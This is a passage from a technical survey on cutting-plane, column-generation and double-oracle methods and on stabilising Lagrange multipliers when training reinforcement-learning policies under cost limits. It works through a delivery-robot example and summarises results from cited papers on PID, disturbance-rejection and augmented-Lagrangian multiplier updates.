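because the dual function is the highest penalised value of any policy and can't be lower than the value of this one.

Slow gives the cut d ≥ 4 + 4λ, which is lowest at λ = 0. Training at that multiplier returns Fast, which gives the cut d ≥ 10 − 4λ. The two lines cross at λ = 0.75, where both equal 7. Training at λ = 0.75 finds no policy with a penalised value above 7, so 7 is the minimum of the dual function. Medium's cut, d ≥ 6, lies below the crossing and has no effect.

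Column generation led to the same training runs in the same order, with the same bounds. Its master problem is the linear-programming dual of the master problem with cuts, so a solver that solves one also returns the solution of the other. The two cuts each have a dual value of 0.5, and these values are the mixing weights. For a CMDP, the two methods therefore differ mostly in notation. Thinking in cuts is more helpful when the coordinator controls something other than multipliers.

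### Costs chosen by an adversary

McMahan and colleagues used Benders cuts to plan against an adversary who sets the costs. A robot has to avoid hidden sensors. It knows their possible placements but cannot detect which one the adversary chose. Each placement gives a different set of costs for the positions on the map. The aim is to find a random mixture of routes with the lowest expected cost against the worst placement.

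The same mathematics covers a policy that must do well on several measures at once. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a welding robot evaluated by three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision. Any of the judges can reject the robot. The adversary's probabilities over the cost functions work like multipliers, except that they sum to one.

The coordinator starts with equal probabilities for all placements. Averaging their costs gives an ordinary planning problem, and a standard planner finds the cheapest route. This route becomes a cut because, whatever probabilities the adversary chooses, it can never obtain more than the route's cost under them. A small linear programme, the master problem, then finds the probabilities with the highest value the cuts allow, and the planner runs again with them. The method ends when the planner returns a route already in the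 master problem. Until then, the cost of the latest route is a lower bound on the value of the game, and the master problem gives an upper bound. The dual values of the cuts are the robot's probabilities for each route.

This works if the list of placements is short. With 100 possible locations and two sensors, there are 4,950 placements, and even storing their costs becomes difficult. The double-oracle method therefore adds a best-response oracle for the adversary. Each player begins with one strategy. In every round, a linear programme solves the game restricted to the strategies found so far. The planner then finds the best route against the adversary's current mixture, the adversary finds the worst placement for the robot's current mixture, and any new strategies are added to the game. If neither strategy is new, neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the solution of the small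 game also solves the full one. In some fairness methods, an auditor takes the adversary's role and finds the most violated constraint.

McMahan and colleagues compared the double-oracle method with solving the full linear programme directly, using a map of a university hall at several resolutions.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Direct solution (s) | Double oracle (s) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
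| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 | 15 |

The direct solver was running short of memory on the three middle problems, so the first two rows give the fairest comparison. In those rows, the double-oracle method was 30 and 12 times as fast as the direct solver. It also beat the single-oracle version on all seven problems, most clearly when there were many placements. In one solution with 32 possible placements, the adversary put 99% of the probability on four of them.

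The planner took at least 90% of the running time, although it was only a shortest-path algorithm. The method depends on the robot being unable to observe the costs. If the robot could check whether a corridor was under surveillance before entering, the problem would become planning with partial information, which is much harder.

### From two oracles to populations of policies

McMahan's *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006) developed the double-oracle idea further and applied it to a large simplified poker game. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact best responses with deep reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles, keeps a population of trained policies for each player and trains each new policy against a mixture of the opponent's population.

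Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, list Barrage Stratego (a small version of the board game) and StarCraft among the successes of this approach. They report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough, even in games with too many states to list. But they prove that the algorithm can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

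Their proof uses a game in which two players name a number at the same time. The player with the higher number earns 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. But if the highest number in the opponent's population is 50, the best response is at most 51, so the highest number in either population rises by at most one per round. Players who spell out their number in 20 binary digits can choose from about a million numbers, while the game needs only a few states per digit. From a random start, the double-oracle method would typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to find an equilibrium in which each player has one fixed policy.

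The result shows that a small solution can still take a long time to find. Both players in this game have a huge number of strategies, so constrained training may not be as slow if its adversary chooses among only a few safety limits.

### One policy for several models

Even without an adversary, a planner may need to plan for several possibilities, because transition probabilities are usually estimates and there may be several candidate models of the same system. In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues look for one deterministic policy with the highest weighted average value across all the models. Each model is easy to solve on its own, but requiring the same policy in all of them makes the problem NP-hard.

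In their Benders version, the master problem proposes a policy, and each model has one subproblem. With the policy fixed, the subproblems are independent, and each only evaluates the policy in its model. Each evaluation gives a cut that bounds the value of every other policy in that model.

These cuts are valid but weak. To cover policies that act differently, the formulation includes a constant M that must be larger than any possible difference in value. Suppose M is 1,000 and a new policy changes the action in a state that the old one reached with probability 0.1. The bound then rises by 100, which is usually too much for the cut to rule anything out.

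Steimle and colleagues also designed a branch-and-bound method that avoids the constant. It first finds an optimal policy for each model separately, which gives an upper bound on the shared policy's value. It then requires these policies to use the same action in one state and period at a time, and abandons a branch when its bound falls below the value of the best shared policy found so far.

The tests used 480 machine-maintenance problems with 5 to 20 models each, allowed 300 seconds per problem, and accepted solutions within 1% of the optimum. The last column of the table covers the smallest problems with 20 strongly differing models.

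| Method | Problems solved | Average remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial solver on the whole problem | 50 | 26.0% |
| Benders cuts | 50 | 34.5% |
| Branch-and-bound | 409 | below 1% |

The 50 problems that the first two methods solved were easy because an optimal policy for the averaged model was already good enough. Steimle and colleagues suspect that the constant M made the Benders version do worse than the commercial solver. Branch-and-bound's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of states and periods, and no test problem had more than eight of either.

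### When a cut is valid

An invalid cut is worse than a loose one because it can remove the optimum, while a loose cut slows the search. *Inexact cuts in Deterministic and Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (Guigues, 2018) shows that a linear subproblem doesn't have to be solved exactly. Any solution that satisfies the dual constraints gives a valid cut, and at the point the coordinator proposed, the cut is loose by no more than the solution's error.

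In the insurance example, λ = 1 and v = 4 satisfy the dual constraints, so z ≤ 4 + L is a valid cut. At a limit of 4, it allows a reward of 8, which is 1 too high. The pair λ = 0.5 and v = 5 violates the constraint for Fast, since 8 × 0.5 + 5 is only 9. Its cut gives the true reward of 7 at a limit of 4, but at a limit of 8 it allows only 9 when the true reward is 10. The master problem's upper bound after insurance would then be 5, which the team already achieves at a limit of 4, so the search would stop there and miss the true optimum of 6.

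Errors can also add up across stages. Guigues studies problems with T stages, each with its own cuts. If the errors in the method's two passes are at most δ and ε per stage, the cost of the plans it finds can stay above the optimum by up to (δ + ε)T(T + 1)/2. With ten stages and errors of 0.1 in each pass, this limit is 11. Solving the subproblems less precisely didn't reliably save time. In 24 test runs, the inexact method was faster in ten, about equal in four and slower in ten.

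A neural network that predicts dual solutions usually satisfies the constraints only approximately, so its cuts may be invalid. In *A Hybrid Reinforcement and Self-Supervised Learning Aided Benders Decomposition Algorithm*, Agyeman, Li and colleagues (2026) build cuts from such predictions and treat the lower bounds only as candidates. They also use a second network to propose solutions to the master problem. The combined method reduced the average solution time from 0.64 to 0.27 seconds and found the optimum in all 100 test problems. However, the test problems differed only in costs that do not affect the subproblem, and the training set contained all 12 possible subproblem inputs, so the prediction network was never tested on an unfamiliar input.

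In constrained training, a policy gives a cut on the dual function. A badly trained policy gives a loose cut, but the cut is still valid if the policy's reward and cost are correct. With loose cuts, the team may still stop too early, as in column generation.

The cut itself becomes invalid when a value network, trained to predict a policy's future reward, overestimates that reward. If the network estimates Slow's reward as 5, the cut becomes d ≥ 5 + 4λ. At λ = 0.75 this requires a value of at least 8, but the true value is 7. The master problem's solution then moves to λ = 0.625 and a value of 7.5, which no mixture can reach. Subtracting a safety margin from the estimate keeps the cut valid if the margin is larger than the error.

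Even with exact values, linear cuts can overestimate the best reward if the function is not concave. If the team must use a single policy, the best reward is 4 for limits below 4, 6 for limits from 4 to just below 8, and 10 for limits of 8 or more. A straight line through the reward of 6 at a limit of 4 must fall below the reward at 0 or at 8, so it is not a valid cut. The tightest valid cut gives 7 at a limit of 4, and the difference of 1 is the duality gap again. *A Spatial Benders Algorithm for Delay Constrained Routing* (2026) deals with a similar problem in network routing, where a single linear cut may not be valid over the whole range. It treats the non-convex part of the function separately.

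Developers can't simply apply cuts to a neural network's weights. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) trains linear classifiers by Benders decomposition, with cuts that approximate the training loss from below, which requires the loss to be convex. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so a cut at one setting of the weights could exclude better settings elsewhere.

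### Learning to choose cuts

Most recent work that combines neural networks with Benders decomposition uses learning to speed up the optimisation. A common target is the trade-off also seen in Freund's power-plant problem, where more cuts per round meant fewer rounds but a larger master problem.

*Learning to Cut* (Cai and Yu, 2026) trains a network to choose 10 of the 100 cuts available in each round. The network scores each cut from 28 numbers, such as the current gap between the bounds and the amount by which the current solution violates the cut. Reinforcement learning rewards it for closing the gap quickly and keeping the master problem easy to solve. The test problems are about where to build charging stations for electric cars when demand is uncertain.

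| Stations × customer sites | All cuts | Support vector machine | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 12 | 238 s | 235 s | 44 s |
| 10 × 15 | 447 s | 449 s | 97 s |
| 20 × 30 | 38.9% gap after an hour | 38.6% gap after an hour | 28.4% gap after an hour |

*Benders Cut Classification via Support Vector Machines for Solving Two-stage Stochastic Programs* (2019) trains a support vector machine to recognise useful cuts. *Accelerating L-shaped Two-stage Stochastic SCUC with Learning Integrated Benders Decomposition* (2023) uses a neural classifier for the same purpose in power-grid scheduling, and labels each training cut by how much it improved the lower bound. *Learning to control inexact Benders decomposition via reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a learned policy to set how precisely the master problem is solved.

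Using a neural network to choose cuts is safer than using it to create them. Cai and Yu solve every subproblem exactly, so each cut is valid whether or not the network selects it. A poor choice can slow or stall the method, but it cannot make the bounds false.

### Cuts in constrained neural training

No published method seems to train a neural network under safety or fairness limits using cuts explicitly called Benders cuts. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses Benders decomposition to check whether a trained neural network's classifications are robust. The master problem proposes which neurons are active, and a linear subproblem finds the smallest margin by which the correct class can outscore the others.

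In constrained training, the method closest to Benders decomposition is the cutting-plane method for CMDPs in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022). In each round, a policy-gradient algorithm, a type also used to train neural policies, finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multipliers. The amounts by which this policy falls below or exceeds its limits give the slope of the dual function. The coordinator uses the slope to discard multipliers that cannot be optimal, then picks the next ones near the middle of the remaining region.

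The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints and depends only weakly on the permitted error, ε. In the earlier methods that Gladin and colleagues use for comparison, it grows in proportion to 1/ε. However, the newer method requires each policy to be accurate to about ε², and they estimate that its total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε³ for the best of the earlier methods.

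Gladin and colleagues also add a small bonus for random behaviour to the objective, which makes the best policy at each multiplier unique. A final training run at the last multipliers therefore returns a usable policy, whereas in the robot example it could return either Fast or Slow. The guarantee covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it requires each policy's exact constraint values, which a team training a large neural policy does not have.

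## Why does training with Lagrange multipliers oscillate, and what steadies it?

Lagrangian relaxation stores only the current multipliers, so developers can adjust them while a single policy trains. This makes it popular for training neural policies under cost limits, but the multipliers and the policy often oscillate instead of settling.

### The subgradient method

Held and Karp developed the method in 1970 and 1971 for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. In a tour, every city has exactly two links. Without that requirement, the problem is to find a short network that is almost a tree, which a simple algorithm can do quickly. Held and Karp gave each city a weight and added it to the length of every link that touches the city. They raised the weight if the city had three links in the solution and lowered it if the city had only one.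 Every solution also gave a lower bound on the length of the best tour. Geoffrion named the approach Lagrangian relaxation in 1974, and Fisher's 1981 survey helped make it a standard tool of integer programming.

The same update works for a CMDP. A policy's penalised value is R + λ(L − C), so wherever one policy is best, the dual function has slope L − C. The coordinator can therefore lower it by moving λ in the direction of C − L, the constraint violation. With a step size α, the update is

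> λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − L))

The maximum keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. The coordinator needs nothing from the subproblem except the policy's cost.

In the delivery-robot example, the limit is 4. Suppose training always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and the team starts at λ = 0 with a step of 0.1.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Dual function | Violation | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
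| 1 | 0 | Fast | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Fast | 8.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Slow | 7.2 | −4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Fast | 8.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Slow | 7.2 | −4 | 0.4 |

After two rounds of Fast, the multiplier alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever, and the policy alternates between Slow, which has a cost of 0, and Fast, which has a cost of twice the limit. Medium has a cost of exactly 4, which is the limit, but training never returns it because it is not the best policy at any multiplier.

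The oscillation comes from the kink in the dual function at λ = 0.75, where the lines for Fast and Slow cross. The slope is −4 to the left of the kink and 4 to the right. At the kink, any number from −4 to 4 is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches the function from below. Zero is one of them, so the function reaches its minimum there. But only the even mixture of Fast and Slow has a violation of zero. A training run that returns one of the two policies always gives a violation of 4 or −4, however close λ is to the optimum.

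A smaller step therefore steadies the multiplier but not the policy. With a step of 0.01, λ takes 19 rounds to pass 0.75 and then alternates between 0.76 and 0.72, while the policy still alternates between Slow and Fast. If the steps shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, the multiplier converges to 0.75, but the policy keeps switching.

A short calculation shows how close a fixed step gets. Write λ* for the optimal multiplier, d* for the lowest value of the dual function and g for the violation. Because the dual function is convex, each update satisfies

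> (new λ − λ*)² ≤ (λ − λ*)² − 2α(d(λ) − d*) + α²g²

The update brings λ closer to the optimum as long as d(λ) exceeds d* by more than αg²/2, which here is 0.1 × 16/2 = 0.8. In the cycle, d(λ) alternates between 7.2 and 8.4, while d* is 7, so d(λ) exceeds d* by exactly 0.8 on average.

Operations researchers often use a step that adapts to this gap. The rule in Fisher's survey divides the difference between d(λ) and a target value by the squared violation, then multiplies by a factor of at most 2. With a factor of 1 and the true optimum of 7 as the target, the step at λ = 0 is 3/16, which takes λ to 0.75 in one update. A team doesn't know the optimum, so it has to use the reward of some feasible policy. If it uses Slow's reward of 4, λ goes to 1.5. The rule also needs d(λ), the value of the dual function, which a half-trained policy does not provide.

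In the classical applications, the switching did little harm because the multipliers mainly provided bounds, and a separate heuristic or tree search found the solution. A team training a robot, however, wants to use the policy itself. Choosing at random among the policies from a whole cycle would give the even mixture, but a training run normally keeps only the last policy.

### One training run instead of many

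*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of this update in reinforcement learning to Borkar, who combined it with actor–critic training in 2005. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates its future reward. Borkar updated everything at once but at different speeds. The multiplier changes slowly enough that it is almost constant while the policy adapts, so the policy is always close to the best response to the current multiplier. Under these conditions the multiplier converges to its optimal value. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) uses separate speeds for the actor, the critic and the multiplier, and applies the scheme to limits on long-run average costs.

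*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) puts the penalty into the reward at every step, so an ordinary actor–critic algorithm can train on the combined signal. PPO-Lagrangian, now a common baseline, does much the same with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restricts how far each update can move the policy. In each round, the current policy acts in the simulator, the coordinator updates λ from the average cost of the episodes, and PPO improves the policy a little at the new λ. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, a run had 35 million steps, divided into 1,750 rounds of 20,000.

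The speeds of the policy and multiplier updates are difficult to balance. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that a slow multiplier allows many rounds of violations before the penalty takes full effect. During training on a real machine, each violation can cause damage. With a faster multiplier, the policy is no longer near its best response when λ changes, so the convergence proofs do not apply. Even a run that starts at the optimal multiplier can drift away from it, because the cost of a partly trained policy is a poor guide to the cost of the final one.

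Developers could avoid multipliers by using an algorithm that enforces the limit in every update. Constrained Policy Optimization, published in 2017, does this approximately by projecting each new policy back towards the permitted set. But in a 2019 comparison cited by Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. Most later work has therefore tried to make the multiplier steadier.

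### Stabilisation in operations research

Multipliers in column generation swing with the same kind of instability, although the master problem keeps all the earlier solutions. Ben Amor, Desrosiers and Frangioni explain in *Stabilization in Column Generation* that the next multipliers can be far from the last and much worse. Even starting at the optimal multipliers has little or no effect on the number of rounds.

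The robot example shows an extreme case. If the master problem contains only Fast, its dual has the single cut d ≥ 10 − 4λ, whose right side falls without limit as λ grows, so the solver has no finite multiplier to return. A sensible estimate of the multiplier, such as 0.8, would have led to Slow at once.

The boxstep method (1975) keeps the multipliers inside a box around the current best guess. If the master problem's solution lies on the edge of the box, the coordinator moves the box there and continues. With a box from 0 to 2, the master problem that contains only Fast returns λ = 2. Training at that multiplier finds Slow, and the next solution is λ = 0.75. In the original problem, the box lets a mixture break the limit for a fixed penalty per unit. Fast alone then scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 instead of being infeasible.

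A softer version applies a penalty when the multipliers leave the box. Ben Amor and colleagues tested it on the problem of assigning vehicles from several depots to timetabled trips. They centred the box on the optimal multipliers, which they already knew.

| Width of the box | Rounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 509 | 4,178 |
| 200 | 119 | 836 |
| 20 | 35 | 118 |
| 2 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 48 |

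Nobody knows the optimal multipliers in advance, so the table shows the benefit of good information, not the reduction a typical user would see. Even the widest box, a thousand times wider than the narrowest, cut the number of rounds by three quarters. A team that has already trained a similar policy under a similar limit has an estimate of the multiplier and could probably use a wide box around it.

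Smoothing is a simpler method, in which the coordinator trains at a weighted average of the master problem's new multiplier and the best earlier one. Suppose the team has tried λ = 0.8 and found Slow. The master problem with Slow alone returns λ = 0. With equal weights, the next training run uses 0.4, the average of 0 and 0.8. That run produces Fast, and the master problem then returns λ = 0.75.

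Bundle methods keep the cuts and add a penalty for moving away from a centre, which is usually the best multiplier so far. With a penalty of 5(λ − centre)², the method begins like the subgradient method with step 0.1. At λ = 0 training finds Fast, and minimising 10 − 4λ + 5λ² gives λ = 0.4. The next multiplier is 0.8, where training finds Slow. The subgradient method would now go back to 0.4 because it uses only Slow's slope, but the bundle method still has Fast's cut. With the penalty added, the two cuts together have their minimum at the kink, λ = 0.75. Once the centre has moved there, the two cuts each have weight one half, so the bundle method also returns the optimal mixture.

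The centre moves only if the true dual function has fallen enough. Otherwise the method adds the new cut and tries again from the old centre. This test prevents the jumps from good multipliers to bad ones, but it requires an accurate value of the dual function, which takes a nearly finished training run for each multiplier tried. Developers who adjust the multiplier during a single run cannot apply this test, and most of their remedies do not use it.

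Ben Amor and colleagues also show that stabilising the multipliers is equivalent to adding a term to the original problem. Keeping the multipliers within a box corresponds to a linear penalty on violations, as above. A quadratic penalty on the multipliers' movement corresponds to a quadratic penalty on violations, which gives the augmented Lagrangian, a classical way to make a constrained problem better behaved. Several machine-learning remedies for oscillation are versions of the augmented Lagrangian.

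### Proportional and derivative terms

Each update in neural training changes the policy only a little, so the policy doesn't jump from Fast to Slow in one round, but training still oscillates. Suppose a stochastic policy can behave like any mixture of Fast and Slow, where f is the share of Fast. Its reward is 4 + 6f and its cost is 8f. Increasing f changes the penalised reward at a rate of 6 − 8λ. In each round, training changes f by 0.125 times this rate, and then the coordinator changes λ by 0.125 times the violation.

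The run below starts at f = 0.5, where the cost is exactly 4, but with a multiplier λ of 0.5, which is too low. The "Gradient only" columns use the ordinary update. The other columns add a term to λ proportional to the current violation.

| Round | Gradient only: cost | λ | Added gain 0.125: cost | λ | Added gain 0.25: cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 6 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.25 |
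| 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.75 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.75 | 6 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.00 |

With the gradient update alone, the cost and the multiplier repeat the same cycle every six rounds. When the cost falls back to the limit in round 3, the multiplier is at its highest, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier does not return to 0.75 until the cost is at its lowest.

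Stooke and colleagues explain this lag with control theory. The gradient update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier therefore runs about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, a pattern they found when training a simulated four-legged robot. Their analysis builds on Platt and Barr, who showed in the 1980s that a system of this kind moves like a weight on a spring. Curvature in the objective and the constraints damps the motion. In the robot example, reward and cost are both linear in f, so there is no curvature to damp it.

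A PID controller adds two terms to the integral. The proportional term reacts to the current violation, and the derivative term reacts to how quickly the cost is changing. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds damping in proportion to the squared slope of the constraint. In the table, the policy with a proportional gain of 0.125 reaches the limit in the second round and stays there. With twice that gain, it oscillates more than with no proportional term at all. The right gain depends on how quickly the policy responds to the multiplier, which varies between tasks and during training.

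As Stooke and colleagues point out, the proportional term adds the same damping as the quadratic penalty that Hestenes and Powell proposed in 1969. The penalty also adds a second term, which can reduce the damping if the constraint is curved. The penalty changes the policy's objective, while the proportional term changes only the multiplier. The derivative term has no such precedent among the classical methods. Stooke and colleagues found that textbooks update the multiplier using only the constraint's value, not its rate of change.

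None of these terms would help if training found the exact best response each round. The policy would then be Fast or Slow at every λ except 0.75, and no rule for choosing λ could hold the cost at 4. PID control works in the second example because the policy moves gradually and can stop halfway between Fast and Slow.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reported that PID updates gave the best results on Safety Gym to date, with much smaller oscillations. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID updates and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both averaged a task score of 2.91. The average safety cost was lower with PID (13.7 versus 16.7), but the worst 1% of episodes had safety costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. On a simulated robot arm, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

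### Disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control. It treats everything unknown about how the cost changes, including noise and the policy's learning, as a single disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from the measured costs, and the controller adjusts the multiplier to compensate.

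The controller also replaces the fixed limit with one that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the real limit, so a policy that begins far above the real limit does not receive a huge penalty at once. If the real limit is 25 and the first policy has a cost of 60, the moving limit starts near 60.

The paper proves that PID control is a special case of its method. In the final formula, the observer's estimate turns into larger proportional, integral and derivative gains, so with a fixed limit the formula is an ordinary PID rule whose three gains are computed from three other numbers. The method adds a moving limit and a way to set the observer's gain automatically from recent costs. The moving limit does not correspond to any of the stabilisers above, which restrict the multipliers and leave the limit unchanged. Moving the limit means temporarily solving an easier problem.

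The table shows the percentage of violations during training on two tasks, in which simulated cars push a box or drive to a goal. PPO and TRPO learn only from the current policy's experience, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse old experience.

| Algorithm | Task | Gradient update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
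| TRPO | CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The new controller had the fewest violations in every row, but on RacecarGoal it made little difference to DDPG and TD3. Even the best combination broke the limit 29% of the time, so training was still not safe.

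An ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal suggests that both new parts matter. The full method had a violation rate of 33%, compared with 65% without the moving limit, 54% without the observer gain, and 79% for PID. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust to its settings because every setting they tried beat PID. But changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, so a team would still have to tune it. After training on a simulated swimmer, the PPO version broke the limit in 14% of cases and the PID version in 28%, with nearly the same reward.

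### A multiplier for every state

In a CMDP, a car can exceed its limit at one crossing and make up for it elsewhere. If the limit has to hold from every state, each state needs its own multiplier. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so some developers train a second neural network to compute the multiplier from the state.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why using a network to set the multipliers makes the oscillation worse. When training raises the multiplier for a dangerous state, it also raises the multipliers for similar states, some of which are safe. Once the policy learns to avoid the dangerous state, that state disappears from the training data. The network can then lose the high multiplier for that state, and the policy may return to it. A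 gradient step on the network's weights also differs from a gradient step on each multiplier, because every weight affects many states.

Their method makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty on violations, which acts immediately while the multipliers catch up. It also calculates a target for each state's multiplier,

> target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) measures the future violations from state x and ρ is the strength of the penalty. The network then learns these targets by ordinary regression. The strength ρ rises by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum, and the network updates only once every 200 policy steps.

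The penalty and the target formula are the classical augmented Lagrangian, applied to each state separately. The penalty corresponds to keeping the new multipliers close to the old ones, by the equivalence in column generation. The regression is new, because the multipliers in operations research are a list of numbers that the coordinator can set exactly.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the limiting policies are optimal. But the proof assumes that the network can represent every target exactly, which rules out the spillover between states that caused the problem. It also assumes that each round finds the best policy, and that reward is concave and violations convex in the policy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that the usual change to occupancy measures is hard to extend to state-wise limits. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect stability in well-behaved problems,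 but the evidence for neural policies comes from the experiments.

The tests covered eight simulated tasks, with five runs each, and compared the method with seven others. It had the best overall combination of reward and cost. An ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly, while PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier were steadier but often achieved lower reward. Replacing only the regression with gradient steps increased the oscillation again. To avoid overly cautious policies, the tests allowed a small expected violation from each state, 0.1 by default, instead of the strict limit of zero.

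### Eight tasks and no best rule

Most papers compare update rules at one limit per task. Spoor and colleagues, in a paper revised in March 2026, tested whether the choice of limit changes the result. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot moves around obstacles on a plane. In the other four, a jointed robot must run forwards without exceeding a speed limit.

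They first trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 and plotted the return (the total reward of an episode) against the cost. The slope of each curve corresponds to the shadow price. They used the curves to choose a fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task, and compared it with the gradient and PID updates. With ten random seeds per setting, the study took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

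The curves had very different shapes. In PointCircle, the slope was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so tightening a limit of 100 would reduce return only a little, while tightening a limit of 15 would reduce it a lot. In PointButton, the slope was roughly constant. In Hopper, it was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. A mixture of policies could achieve a higher return than the single policies did where the Hopper curve dips.

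The best fixed multiplier varied just as much, so one that works in one task is a poor guess for another. For a limit of 25, it ranged from 0.73 in PointPush to 4.33 in PointButton, even though the training rescaled the reward and cost gradients so that a multiplier of 1 gave them equal weight in every task.

The next table gives the average return and average cost, separated by a slash, over the last 5% of training. The last column shows the method with the highest return among those whose average cost was within the limit.

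| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | Fixed |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 | PID |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | Gradient |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 | None |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | Gradient |
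| PointButton | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 | PID |
| PointPush | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | Gradient |
| PointPush | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | Gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | 1,713 / 347.5 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | Gradient |
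| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410.2 | 3,400 / 381.7 | 4,089 / 417.8 | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 283.8 | 2,940 / 315.4 | 3,366 / 387.0 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506.3 | 2,727 / 323.5 | 2,204 / 376.7 | Gradient |

The gradient update was best in seven settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the navigation tasks, the gradient update won three of the four comparisons at a limit of 10, and PID won three of the four at a limit of 25. A paper that tested only one of these limits would have clearly favored one method and missed that the ranking changed with the limit.

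The gradient update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and each of the other updates did so in nine. Some failures were tiny, such as a cost of 25.5 in PointGoal, but others were large, such as PID's cost of 27.5 in the same task when the limit was 10.

The comparison is weaker evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with the derivative term switched off. The integral gain was 0.0001, while the gradient update had a step size of 0.035, so the differences may come as much from the speed of the multiplier as from the proportional term. The tests also used only PPO. In a preliminary experiment on PointCircle with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, the curve of return against cost had a different shape.

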